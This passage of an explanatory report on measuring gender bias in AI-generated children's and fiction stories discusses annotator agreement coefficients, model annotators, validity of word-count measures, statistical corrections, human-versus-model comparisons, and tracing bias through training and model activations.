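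*Scott's pi* assumes that both annotators have the same labeling habits, so it pools their labels. Together they use "supporter" 25 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and pi is 0.467. *Fleiss' kappa* extends this approach to three or more annotators.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

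Alpha is 0.469 here, slightly higher than pi because it corrects for small samples. It is useful because it allows any number of annotators, copes with missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from −2 to +2, for example, it can penalize a disagreement between −2 and +2 more than one between +1 and +2.

For the study by Kumar and colleagues, the share of unanimous answers gives a rough estimate of Fleiss' kappa. All three annotators agreed on 76 percent of the English pairs. On the other 24 percent, only two agreed, which is one of the three possible pairs of annotators. Average agreement was therefore 0.76 + 0.24 ÷ 3 = 0.84. If chance agreement was about one half, kappa was about 0.68, close to the published 0.66. The published figure for Hindi is 0.69. In both languages, agreement was somewhat higher for texts about women than for texts about men,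 but each group contained only 25 pairs.

Kumar and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", a label that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 for values from 0.61 to 0.80. Such labels are conventions, and a coefficient in that range doesn't guarantee that annotators agree about every category.

The correction for chance matters when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each label two of 100 characters as dependents, with no overlap. They agree on the other 96 characters, so their observed agreement is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961, which puts kappa just below 0.

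### Two linguists and four roles

Su and colleagues had two linguistics researchers label 100 items from GPT-4's thirty-word scenes. They chose 92 at random and deliberately added eight dependents, because that role was rare. The linguists agreed on 93 items, including all eight dependents, and the paper gives chance agreement as 0.183. Scott's pi is then:

(0.93 − 0.183) ÷ (1 − 0.183) = 0.914

This is very high agreement, but the chance figure of 0.183 can't be right for four labels. Chance agreement under Scott's pi is lowest when all the labels are equally common, and with four labels that minimum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. A value of 0.183 would be possible if the researchers treated each combination of the man's and the woman's roles as a separate label, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. The conclusion hardly changes, since pi would be 0.907 with chance agreement of 0.25, and about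 0.90 with roles as unevenly distributed as in the full set of scenes.

### Settling disputes

Researchers usually need one final label for each item. They should calculate agreement between annotators before choosing that label, because a single label doesn't show where the annotators disagreed.

The two linguists discussed their seven disputed items until they agreed. Discussion can catch oversights, such as a missed sentence, but the more confident person may simply win. Che and colleagues had a third person decide when two annotators disagreed about a character's gender. Kumar and colleagues used a majority vote. With three annotators and two options, a vote always produces an answer, but with four roles the annotators might each choose a different one, so the researchers also need a rule for three-way splits. For the bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues took the median of three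 scores, so −1, 0 and +2 would become 0.

Whichever method they use, researchers should keep the original labels, because a final label of "supporter" doesn't show whether the annotators agreed immediately or only after a long discussion.

### Testing a model annotator

GPT-4o labeled the roles in all 1,860 shared scenes. It matched the linguists' final labels on 95 of the 100 items. If each of the seven disputes was settled in favor of one of the two original labels, the linguists' original labels matched the final ones 96.5 percent of the time on average, so GPT-4o was almost as accurate as a linguist.

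GPT-4o may have been much less accurate at identifying dependents, the rare role. The scenes contain 3,720 characters, so if 5 percent of the labels are wrong, there are 186 errors, which is more than the total of about 165 characters that GPT-4o labeled as dependents.

The overall score doesn't show how GPT-4o did on the eight dependents in the sample, and even a perfect result on them would be weak evidence of high accuracy. If its true accuracy on dependents were 63 percent, it would still get all eight right about 2.5 percent of the time (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025), which is the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Eight correct answers would therefore be consistent with a true accuracy as low as 63 percent. To establish an accuracy of at least 90 percent by the same method, the researchers would need about 35 dependents and no errors.

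Su and colleagues also seem to have found the eight through GPT-4o's labels. Checking such a sample can show whether the characters GPT-4o calls dependents really are dependents, but not how many dependents it labels as something else. To estimate that number, people have to label a large random sample.

Accuracy may also differ by gender. The sample contained 50 items about men and 50 about women. If all five errors concerned women, GPT-4o was right about every man but only 90 percent of the women. Errors of that size couldn't explain why women were supporters about twice as often as men, but they could create a gap of a few percentage points, such as the one between how often women and men were leaders in public places, where women were slightly ahead.

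Researchers who revise a model's instructions until it matches the human labels need a final test on labels they didn't use for the revisions. Johnson and colleagues split 400 hand-labeled passages in half. They used one half to test three language models on the nine rated qualities, then had one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, label 25,000 more passages. They trained NarraBERT, a smaller model that can label millions of passages cheaply, on Gemma's labels and tested it on the other half of the hand-labeled passages.

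People agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.75 on five qualities that the researchers group under "agency", which here covers characters' perspectives, emotions, thoughts, changes and conflicts, not only acting and deciding. On four qualities related to setting, the average was 0.69. Averaged over all nine qualities, the language models agreed with people at 0.71 and NarraBERT at 0.68. Agreement on individual qualities fell as low as 0.49 for the language models and 0.52 for NarraBERT, so some labels may be unreliable even though the averages are good.

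Researchers can test whether irrelevant details affect a model's answer when it compares two texts. Pauli and colleagues ran three such tests on GPT-4o, which compared pairs of persuasive texts on 19 categories, including warmth and directness.

- They swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-4o's judgments were consistent 75 percent of the time for messages and 81 percent for arguments, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders. Judging 150 pairs of messages twice cost less than $1.50.
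- They replaced gendered words with neutral ones. The results barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new averages for the 19 categories.
- They repeated the comparison with another model, Qwen2.5 72B. Its category averages had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

These correlations concern averages over all the pairs, so they support the overall pattern but don't show that the judgment on any particular pair is right.

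As another precaution, Le Jeune and colleagues used three models and accepted the majority answer. If each model is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 percent when all three make the same errors. Models trained on similar text probably share some errors, so agreement among them can't replace a check by people. Even for gender, which the models annotated correctly in all 30 stories that the study checked, the true accuracy could be as low as 88 percent, and the check covered only two of the ten languages.

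In the same study, 23 models and a human panel rated how far each association, such as one between women and administrative jobs, reinforces a harmful stereotype. The correlation between their ratings was 0.62, but the models rated associations involving gender as more harmful than people did, and those involving age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. A model asked how sexist a story is may therefore rate it as more sexist than human readers would.

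### Do word counts match what readers notice?

Muthukumarana and colleagues used annotators to check their word counts as well as a model. The researchers asked three readers to read both stories in each of the 50 matched pairs completely, judge the characters' actions and the overall message instead of isolated words, and give brief evidence from the text where possible.

The researchers then compared the readers' median scores with the differences in word counts, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also used a model that the paper calls "GPT Astra-6" to score the same pairs.

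| Quality | Correlation between readers and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion and warmth | 0.672 |
| Agency and assertiveness | 0.249 |
| Family and domestic life | 0.120 |
| Ability and problem-solving | 0.044 |

The readers agreed well on all four qualities, with alphas between 0.758 and 0.797, so inconsistent readers can't explain the low correlations. Alpha was even higher for work and career, at 0.850, but was based on only 13 pairs. The story that readers found warmer usually contained more communion words, but the count of ability words barely predicted which story's characters they found more capable.

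Part of the reason may be that stories often show ability and agency through action. "She tied the rope to the oak and climbed down to the fox" shows a capable, decisive character without using an obvious word for either quality. Warmth more often appears directly, in words such as "kind" and "love".

The stories are also too short for word counts to be reliable for a single pair. At the rates in the full dataset, an average story contains about nine communion words, six agency words, four ability words and one family word. With so few words, one or two chance repetitions can reverse the difference between two stories. These chance differences mostly cancel out across tens of thousands of stories, so the overall averages may still be meaningful despite the weak correlation on 50 pairs. But given that weak correlation, the higher rate of agency words in stories for sons is not yet good evidence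 that readers would find the characters more agentic. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore interpret their main results as differences in language, not in what the characters do.

Word counts agreed somewhat better with readers' scores on the balance between agency and communion, with a correlation of 0.492. Communion may account for much of this correlation, since agency words alone were only weakly related to what readers noticed.

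Agreement between the model and the readers' median was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.184 to 0.359. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so an answer one step away on the five-point scale got three-quarters credit. It is not directly comparable with the readers' alpha, because the two coefficients penalize disagreements differently. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the researchers could check by calculating the same weighted kappa between each reader and the median of the other two. Until they do, these results are a good reason not to replace the readers with the model on this task.

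### Why the results differ

The table brings together the main results. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Task | Agreement among people | Model labels compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Choose one of four roles in a thirty-word story | Pi 0.914 | 95% correct |
| Muthukumarana and colleagues | Compare two bedtime stories, ties allowed | Alpha 0.758 to 0.797 | Kappa 0.184 to 0.359 |
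| Kumar and colleagues | Choose the more stereotyped text, no ties | Kappa 0.66 (English), 0.69 (Hindi) | – |
| Pauli and colleagues | Compare two persuasive texts, ties allowed | Alpha as low as 0.09 | Same overall pattern |
| Johnson and colleagues | Rate three-sentence passages from 1 to 5 | Average alpha 0.75 (agency), 0.69 (setting) | Average alpha 0.71 (language models), 0.68 (NarraBERT) |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Identify 19 attributes of a main character | – | 86.5% correct |

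Some annotation tasks require less interpretation than others. Names and pronouns usually make the main character's gender clear, and a thirty-word scene contains few actions that could affect a role label. Judging in which of two complete stories the main character shows more initiative requires weighing many details, and a model may weigh them differently from a person.

The texts in a pair also differ more in some studies than in others. Two bedtime stories from the same request can have different heroes and plots. The persuasive messages were two or three sentences long, and both messages in a pair made the same request, so annotators often had to choose based on a word or two. The annotators' preparation varied too. Johnson and colleagues did much of the human labeling themselves, using a framework they had designed, while Pauli and colleagues relied on volunteers and paid online workers.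 No two of these studies differ in only one respect, so the figures don't show which factor matters most.

Pauli and colleagues' results are the most surprising, because their annotators disagreed about individual texts but confirmed the overall pattern. The annotators chose the text for a woman as warmer significantly more often, and the text for a man as more practical. The paper gives the range of alpha as "0.09 to 20.2". The upper figure must be a misprint, since alpha can't exceed 1, but the researchers describe agreement on individual texts as low.

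Low agreement between annotators can occur alongside a significant average difference. Suppose two annotators each judge 150 pairs, and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the message to the woman as warmer, independently of the other. They make the same choice 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With the order of the messages random, chance agreement is 50 percent, so the agreement coefficient is only 0.04. But between them they choose the woman's message about 180 times out of 300, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. Labels like these can detect an average difference between two large groups of texts, but they are too unreliable to identify which texts cause it.

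Validation can also test the wrong thing. Kumar and colleagues gave every text an automatic bias score and present their annotators' choices as support for it. The choices show that people often found the texts with a specified personality more stereotyped, but they don't show that people and the score agreed about which text in each pair was worse. To test that, the researchers would have to count how often the annotators chose the text with the more extreme score.

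### Who the annotators are

High agreement may partly reflect how similar the annotators are. The three people who compared the bedtime stories were all native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25, fluent in English, with a background in engineering. Their alphas show that people like them can apply the codebook consistently. Parents or teachers, or readers from the 35 countries in the prompts, might agree with one another just as well but give different answers from these three.

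The annotators' gender may also matter. In the survey by Hentschel and colleagues, men rated women as less agentic than men in general, while women saw a gap only in some respects. Male and female panels might therefore interpret the same heroine differently. Pauli and colleagues recruited three women and four men to judge the messages. For the arguments, they used 11 online workers in the United Kingdom or the United States, all native English speakers with a degree in the arts or humanities. Panels this small can show that the annotators were not all alike, but they can't show how women's judgments differ from men's.

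Le Jeune and colleagues used a much larger panel of 247 people, balanced by gender, because they wanted to know what the public considers harmful. Each person judged 50 associations, and each association received about eight ratings. The stories were in ten languages, but the whole panel was drawn from the United Kingdom, so its ratings can't show whether an association common in the Hindi stories would offend readers in India.

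The choice of annotators should depend on the question. Two trained linguists are well suited to judging whether Anna follows Tom's lead, but they have no special authority on whether a mother would want her daughter to hear the story.

### When disagreement is information

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence or confusing two characters, and discussion usually corrects them. Others come from a gap in the codebook, as with the scene in which Anna hands over the wrench before Tom asks. A new rule solves this problem, as long as annotators also apply it to the stories they have already labeled.

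Other disagreements remain even when people read carefully. One reader may see Anna as a supporter because she holds the lamp, while another may see her as dependent because she is worried until Tom repairs the engine. A codebook can raise agreement by requiring everyone to choose "supporter", as the entry above does. But if many readers see her as dependent, the rule removes a reaction that researchers studying stereotypes might want to record. They could instead report that, say, 60 percent of readers chose "supporter" and 40 percent "dependent".

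The same is true of judgments about harm. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 have a median of 4, and so do eight ratings of 4. Only the full set of ratings shows that raters in the first case were sharply divided.

Researchers can tell a real difference of opinion from carelessness by having the same people label some of the stories again a few weeks later. An annotator who calls Anna a supporter in March and a dependent in April is probably guessing, or finds the scene ambiguous. If two annotators disagree in March and each repeats their answer in April, they have different but stable readings of the story. Researchers can then check whether the readings differ by age, gender or background, which takes many more than three annotators.

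## Deciding whether a difference is a bias

If stories for sons contain more agency words than stories for daughters, that is a difference. Calling it a bias involves further claims, which studies often don't distinguish from one another. The table separates four claims and applies them to the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Bedtime stories |
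|---|---|---|
| The stories differ by gender | Matched prompts in several wordings, and a test that allows for similar stories | Shown for word use |
| The difference matches a stereotype | Independent evidence of the stereotype, and a measure that captures it | Shown for word use, less clear for what readers notice |
| It exceeds what people write or what is true of the world | Human stories from similar prompts, or real-world figures | Not tested |
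| It harms someone | A statement of who suffers what harm, with reasons or evidence | Not tested |

A study can support one of these claims without the others. The doctors in GPT-3.5's stories were nearly all women, which is far from the real share but contradicts the stereotype that doctors are men. A model that exactly copied the gender roles in old fairy tales would repeat a stereotype without being more stereotyped than the tales people wrote.

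### Is there a difference?

Researchers who generate many stories from each prompt can mistake a quirk of one prompt for a general pattern. In a hypothetical study, a model writes 200 stories about a man and 200 about a woman in each of ten settings. In nine settings, the man and the woman each solve the problem in half their stories. In the tenth, a garage, the man solves it in 150 stories and the woman in 50. Overall, men solve the problem in 52.5 percent of their stories and women in 47.5 percent. In a test that treats all 4,000 stories as independent, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is only about 1 in 600.

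Comparing the ten settings gives a different answer. The gap is 50 percentage points in one setting and zero in the other nine, so it averages 5 points with a standard error of 5. Chance would produce an average at least that far from zero about a third of the time. The model clearly treats men and women differently in garages, but the study provides no good evidence that it does so across settings in general.

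The same reasoning applies to models. Muthukumarana and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.8 to 9.3 percent for the increase in agency words in stories for sons. They calculated it by resampling combinations of model, country and storyteller, but kept the set of models fixed, so the interval doesn't cover models outside the study.

Testing many words or traits at once produces false alarms, and the usual corrections differ in how strictly they prevent them. If four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first three are significant at the 5 percent level without a correction.

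- *Holm's method*, which Muthukumarana and colleagues used, limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent. It multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and the next by two. The results are 0.016, 0.045 and 0.06, so two findings survive.
- *The Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings that researchers keep. It compares the smallest p-value with a quarter of 0.05, the next with two quarters and so on. Here it keeps three findings.
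- *The Benjamini–Yekutieli method* is a stricter version that works however the tests depend on one another. It would keep only the first finding. Le Jeune and colleagues used it to pick out specific pairs, such as women and administrative jobs.

A correction covers only the tests that researchers include in it. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared eight pairs of categories, such as agency and communion, and corrected for eight tests within each model. Across 15 models, the chance of at least one false alarm could still be about 54 percent if the models' results were independent and no real differences existed. False alarms can't explain the main result, because 14 of the 15 models had a significant result on the test for agency and communion, but they would be a concern if someone singled out one model's result on another pair.

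Large samples create the opposite problem, because they make even trivial differences statistically significant. If men solve the problem in 50.5 percent of stories and women in 49.5 percent, a study with 1,000 stories about each will usually find no significant difference. With 100,000 about each, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 attempts, but the gap is still only one percentage point. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand how large a difference has to be to matter.

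Muthukumarana and colleagues set such a margin when they tested whether the storyteller's gender affected the results, treating changes of less than about 10 percent as small. By that standard, the differences between daughters and sons in agency words (8.5 percent) and communion words (6.7 percent) would be small, while those in sociability, ability and assertiveness would not. The researchers did not apply the margin to these differences, and they note that a result within it doesn't rule out stereotyping.

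### Does it match a stereotype?

Evidence of the stereotype has to come from outside the stories, because otherwise researchers can find a stereotype to fit almost any result. GPT-4 used "lonely" more often in its stories about men, which fits the image of the solitary, stoic man, but the opposite result would have fitted the image of the sad woman. Researchers can prevent this by naming the stereotype and the direction they expect before they look at the results.

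Chen and colleagues took their occupational stereotypes from an independent source, a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men on a scale from 1 to 7. But those ratings were more than twenty years old by then, so newer ones would be a better test of current stereotypes.

The measure must also capture what the stereotype is about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, such as agency, from the procedure used to measure it, such as counting words. Confusing the two can do serious harm. Some American health systems used models that estimated patients' need for care from the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Only 18 percent of the patients whom one such model selected for extra help were Black.

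A word count can fail in a similar way, because it misses agency that a story shows only through action. Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks that would help to detect such problems. Applied to a count of agency words, they lead to questions like these:

- Does the lexicon cover everything that agency includes, such as making decisions, or only part of it? (content validity)
- Does the count agree with a trusted measure, such as careful readers' ratings? (convergent validity)
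- Does it also pick up something else, such as how many stories are adventures? (discriminant validity)
- What happens when people act on the result? (consequential validity)

The last question matters to anyone who wants to improve a model, because a developer could raise the score by adding "brave" to every story for a daughter without giving any heroine a decision to make. Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can be good enough for comparing vocabulary but too weak to support claims about what characters do.

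### Are models more biased than people?

To compare models with people, researchers need stories that both wrote from the same prompts. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) compares human stories with stories by GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The 272,600 human stories came from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. GPT-3.5 wrote 206,226 stories from 97,219 of the same prompts. The researchers told it to write each story in 500 words, as a Reddit user who wanted upvotes.

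Software identified each story's protagonist as the most-mentioned character, and the COMeT model inferred that character's traits. The researchers scored the traits on six dimensions. The table shows the average score for female protagonists minus the average for male ones, measured in standard deviations across all the stories, including both those by people and those by GPT-3.5.

| Dimension | Human stories | GPT-3.5 stories |
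|---|---|---|
| Valence (positive) | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal (active) | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance (in control) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

In their stories, people and GPT-3.5 both portrayed women as more positive, less active and less powerful than men, and associated them more with appearance and less with intellect. All these differences are statistically significant, but most are tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human-written story about a man would score higher on intellect than one about a woman 51 percent of the time.

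GPT-3.5's stories show a wider gap between women and men than the human stories on all six dimensions, which suggests that the model exaggerated the human pattern. Huang and colleagues conclude only that the biases are similar. Their significance tests compare women with men within each set of stories, but don't test whether one gap is larger than the other, as a claim of exaggeration would require. The two sets also differ in narration. GPT-3.5 mostly wrote in the third person, while people often wrote in the first person, and the gender comparison leaves first-person stories out.

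The answer also depends on whether researchers compare the gap between male and female characters or the scores of each group separately. GPT-3.5 gave protagonists of both genders more power than human writers did, so its women scored higher on power (0.24) than the men in human stories (−0.38). It also described both genders less in terms of appearance. Within its own stories, however, women were still less powerful than men, and by a wider margin than in human stories. Someone who compared only the heroines would miss this and conclude that GPT-3.5 was less stereotyped than people. For a child who hears only the model's stories, the gap between its heroes and heroines is the more relevant comparison.

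Later comparisons mostly address other questions. *Neutrality Bites* is an exception, since its survey made it possible to compare how often people and newer models made an animal female. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that the models' characters were more likely than human-written ones to change during a story, such as from sad to joyful. A general difference like this is another reason to compare the gap between women and men in human and model stories, not just the women. A natural next step would be to repeat the Reddit comparison with current models, since the human stories already exist.

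### When every story is the same

A model can exaggerate a human tendency by writing the same kind of story repeatedly. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in total. Each prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan.

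The details varied by country, but one plot dominated. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organizing an event such as a festival. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories had the same title, "The Whispering Pines".

Rettberg and Wigers argue that language models amplify common patterns and leave out unusual ones because they generate text from statistical probabilities. They compare the American stories with Hallmark's television films, a famously formulaic genre. The main character returns to her hometown in most of the model's American stories, compared with 40 percent of 424 Hallmark films in a New York Times analysis they cite.

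The study did not measure gender bias, but the same process could turn a mild stereotype into a nearly universal one. Suppose human writers have the man repair the engine in 60 percent of garage stories, and choose the stereotyped option equally often for who worries, who speaks first and who needs rescuing. If they make these choices independently, all four stereotypes appear together in 13 percent of their stories (0.6⁴). A model that always chose the more common option would combine all four in every story. It would add no new stereotypes, but its readers would never see the alternatives.

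A model's tendency to repeat the same choice can also work against a stereotype. If heroines are slightly more common than heroes, a model that always picks the more common option will write only heroines. The typical American story from gpt-4o-mini has a female lead who takes charge and revives her town. She also gives up her life in the city to stay there. Without matching stories about men, we can't tell whether the model writes that ending only for women.

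Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that their prompt may have contributed to the similarity, and asking for a national story could well encourage stories about traditions and festivals. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) provide better evidence in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They used 44 varied prompts from the same Reddit forum and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They presented a reference story with two others from the same prompt and asked which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference.

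Human judges read a reference story by one model, then chose between a story by another model and one by a person. They chose the other model's story 91 percent of the time. In a larger automated comparison, when the reference came from one of the larger models, a second story by that model was usually chosen 80 to 90 percent of the time. When the reference came from a person, another human story was chosen only 31 percent of the time. This comparison sets one model against many human authors, who differ from one another. But different models' stories also resembled each other, so a parent who switched between models might not find much more variety.

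### Should stories reflect the world?

Even a perfectly measured difference is a bias only by some standard. One view is that it is acceptable for fiction to reflect society as it is. Most carpenters are men, so a story about a male carpenter is realistic, and a writer who never showed inequality would give a false picture of many times and places. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that models that generate too many female characters could misrepresent the workforce.

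Muthukumarana and colleagues start from the opposing principle that an open request should not produce a narrower story just because the child is a girl or a boy. Even if most engineers are men, we can't infer from that whether a particular girl would enjoy a story about building a bridge.

The choice of standard can reverse a result. If women are 10 percent of real carpenters and 30 percent of the carpenters in a model's stories, the model overrepresents women by 20 percentage points compared with the workforce and underrepresents them by 20 points compared with an even split. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness measures are really disagreements about what fairness means. More data can't settle whether 30 percent is too high or too low, so researchers have to defend the standard they chose.

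The argument that stories should reflect society has three weaknesses. It can justify a realistic mix of men and women in a job, but not a model that makes every carpenter a man. Models also learn from text, which is not an accurate record of the world. Rettberg and Wigers give the example of Wikipedia, where profiles of men focus more on careers and profiles of women more on family. Finally, many differences in stories, such as how often a girl outwits a dragon, have no real-world rate to match.

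The opposing principle is also difficult to apply, because it requires deciding when a difference becomes a restriction. Nearly all the bedtime stories contained both agency and communion words, so the daughters' stories differed in emphasis but did not exclude either. Muthukumarana and colleagues accept that their word counts don't establish restriction. A better test would be to list the activities in each set of stories. If heroes built, explored, cooked and healed in the stories for sons, while heroines only cooked and healed in those for daughters, the range in the daughters' stories would clearly be narrower.

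The request should determine which principle applies. A user who asks for a realistic story set in a 1950s hospital has reason to expect mostly female nurses. The second principle fits better when a parent asks for a bedtime story for a daughter, because the parent has not asked for a realistic depiction of society.

### Who is harmed, and how?

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) warns against leaving this question unanswered. Many of the 146 papers it surveys on bias in language technology never explain why the behavior they measure is harmful, or to whom. Some justify their work by pointing to supposed later effects on decisions such as hiring. About a fifth of the papers mention unfair access to resources or opportunities as a motivation, but only four propose a way to measure it.

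Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans. A representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for example when it demeans the group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. They argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. A researcher who accepts this argument doesn't have to show that a story led to an allocational harm.

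A story probe should still specify the harm, for example that girls whose parents request stories for them rarely hear about a girl who solves a problem by herself. This claim identifies the people affected, what they miss and what to count, whereas "the model is biased against women" is too vague to test. The same exercise might reveal a harm to boys, whose stories contained fewer words about being sociable.

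Researchers can also ask people which portrayals they consider harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues asked their British panel whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether the pattern is common in real life. Keeping these questions separate is sensible because an association can be both accurate and harmful.

The models that wrote the stories broadly agreed with the panel about harm. They rated associations involving gender as more harmful than people did, but only by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. If one of the eight people who rated a typical association had chosen one point higher, the average rating would have changed by about as much. Across all associations, the models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious about gender because fairness research has long concentrated on it.

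These ratings measure opinions about harm, not harm itself. The participants also judged short statements of an association rather than the stories, and might have reacted differently to a sympathetic character in a full plot. About 90 percent of them were white. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited only in the United Kingdom because they expected a more varied panel to give less consistent ratings.

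### Effects on children

Showing that generated stories change children's beliefs requires evidence from children, which none of these story probes collected. Muthukumarana and colleagues predict in their conclusion that the stereotyping they found "would have gradual effects on children", but their data can't confirm this, and they acknowledge in their limitations that the results don't establish direct psychological harm.

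The prediction is plausible because small differences add up. At the rates in the study, a daughter who heard one story every night for a year would hear about 2,170 agency words, and a son about 2,350. But this difference in exposure doesn't show whether either child would notice or remember it. Children also learn about gender from their families, schools and other books, which could strengthen or outweigh what they learn from the stories.

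Studies of ordinary picture books could show whether stories can influence children's ideas about gender, but not how much generated stories do so. A book with an openly traditional plot may differ far more from the book it is compared with than generated stories do from each other, if they differ by only half an agency word on average.

A direct test would randomly assign families to one of two versions of a storytelling app. One would tell the model's usual stories, and the other would give girls and boys the same range of roles. Researchers would ask the children who can be a leader, fix a machine or look after a baby, once at the start and again after several months. They would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. A third group hearing ordinary human-written books would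 show whether the generated stories had a different effect from the books they replaced.

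## Finding the cause and testing a remedy

A gender difference in a model's stories can arise at several points in training, or when a story is generated. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then use instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Many also adjust the model to earn higher scores from a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like a response. When somebody requests a story, the result also depends on the prompt and on the sampling method, which picks words using the model's probabilities.

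To find out whether one of these causes a difference, researchers have to change it and keep the rest the same.

| Possible source | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training text | Two models trained on texts that differ only in how they portray women and men |
| Instruction tuning | One model before and after tuning |
| Reward model | One model before and after training with the reward model |
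| Sampling method | One model and prompt, with two sampling methods |
| Prompt | One model and sampling method, with two wordings |

Anyone can reword a prompt, but comparing training stages requires access to earlier versions of a model, and training a large model twice is very expensive. Researchers therefore often rely on indirect evidence about training.

### Tracing an association through training

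Su and colleagues searched three stages for the origins of the links between gender and their 62 urban places. None of these experiments used stories.

For the training text, they took 100,000 documents per place from C4, a large public collection of web text. They counted the sentences that mentioned both the place and a gendered word such as "she" or "uncle", and divided by the number of words for that gender, so that men would not score higher just because texts mention them more. The women's share for a place is:

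women's share = women's rate ÷ (women's rate + men's rate)

If "kitchen" appears with 3 in every 1,000 words for women and 2 in every 1,000 words for men, the women's share is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. Words for women appeared disproportionately with private places, and words for men with public or stereotypically masculine ones.

To examine the effect of instruction tuning, the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama 3 8B assigned to men and women before and after tuning. The untuned model strongly favored men everywhere. The tuned model favored women in some places, but the main stereotyped pairings remained. Part of the untuned model's preference for men may have been a preference for the first option, because the standard question names men first and the order of the options strongly affected the tuned model's answers.

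In the reward modeling test, two public reward models scored the answers to the forced-choice question, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the model's choice. The models agreed on 17 of the 19 private places, including women in the kitchen and men in the garage. This method always produces a winner, so a tiny preference counts as much as a large one.

Su and colleagues conclude that the bias is embedded and reinforced at every stage. Their experiments show similar associations at each stage, but not that one stage passes them to the next. C4 is only one of many sources of training text. To show reinforcement, the researchers would have to compare a model before and after training with one of the reward models. They acknowledge that their results reveal trends rather than causes.

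The researchers also compared the models with real-world figures to see whether the models merely reflect society. In a Chicago survey, 72 percent of women and 52 percent of men had used professional salon services, but the models gave men an average probability of 0.6 percent in a beauty salon. Women make up roughly 27 to 37 percent of the world's industrial and manufacturing workers, but the models gave them 4.3 percent in factories and industrial parks. The researchers call these figures illustrative. The survey measured whether people had ever used a salon, which doesn't show who is in one on a given day. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one for nursing homes, because the models were asked only who is *more likely* to be there.

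The tracing can't explain why GPT-4 made men the acting characters more often in its stories. To find out, researchers would need to run a story probe on several versions of one model. An untuned model may not follow a request for a story, so they could have every version continue a story from its opening sentence, as Lucy and Bamman did with GPT-3.

### Why decodable does not mean causal

Researchers can also look for a cause inside a finished model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. If the activations contain information about the listener's gender, changing them might change the story.

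Muthukumarana and colleagues first trained a classifier to tell from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in their bedtime-story study, whether a prompt mentioned a daughter or a son. On prompts about countries left out of its training data, the classifier was right at least 99.75 percent of the time at each of the three layers they tested. This is unsurprising, because the prompt specified the child's gender.

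For 96 combinations of country and storyteller, they then took the prompt for a son and replaced its last token's activations at one layer with those from the matching prompt for a daughter. They also did the reverse. As a control, they made random changes of the same size, since any disturbance might alter a story. They tested three layers, two directions and two outcomes (agency words and communion words), which gave 12 comparisons.

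None showed a reliable difference between the swap and the random change. The smallest p-value was 0.744 after correction for multiple tests, and that effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Giving a daughter's prompt the activations from a son's prompt slightly increased communion words, which were less common in stories for sons.

The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a large effect. Without any swap, the stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per thousand than the stories for daughters. The confidence intervals suggest that no swap transferred more than about half of the agency difference or a fifth of the communion difference.

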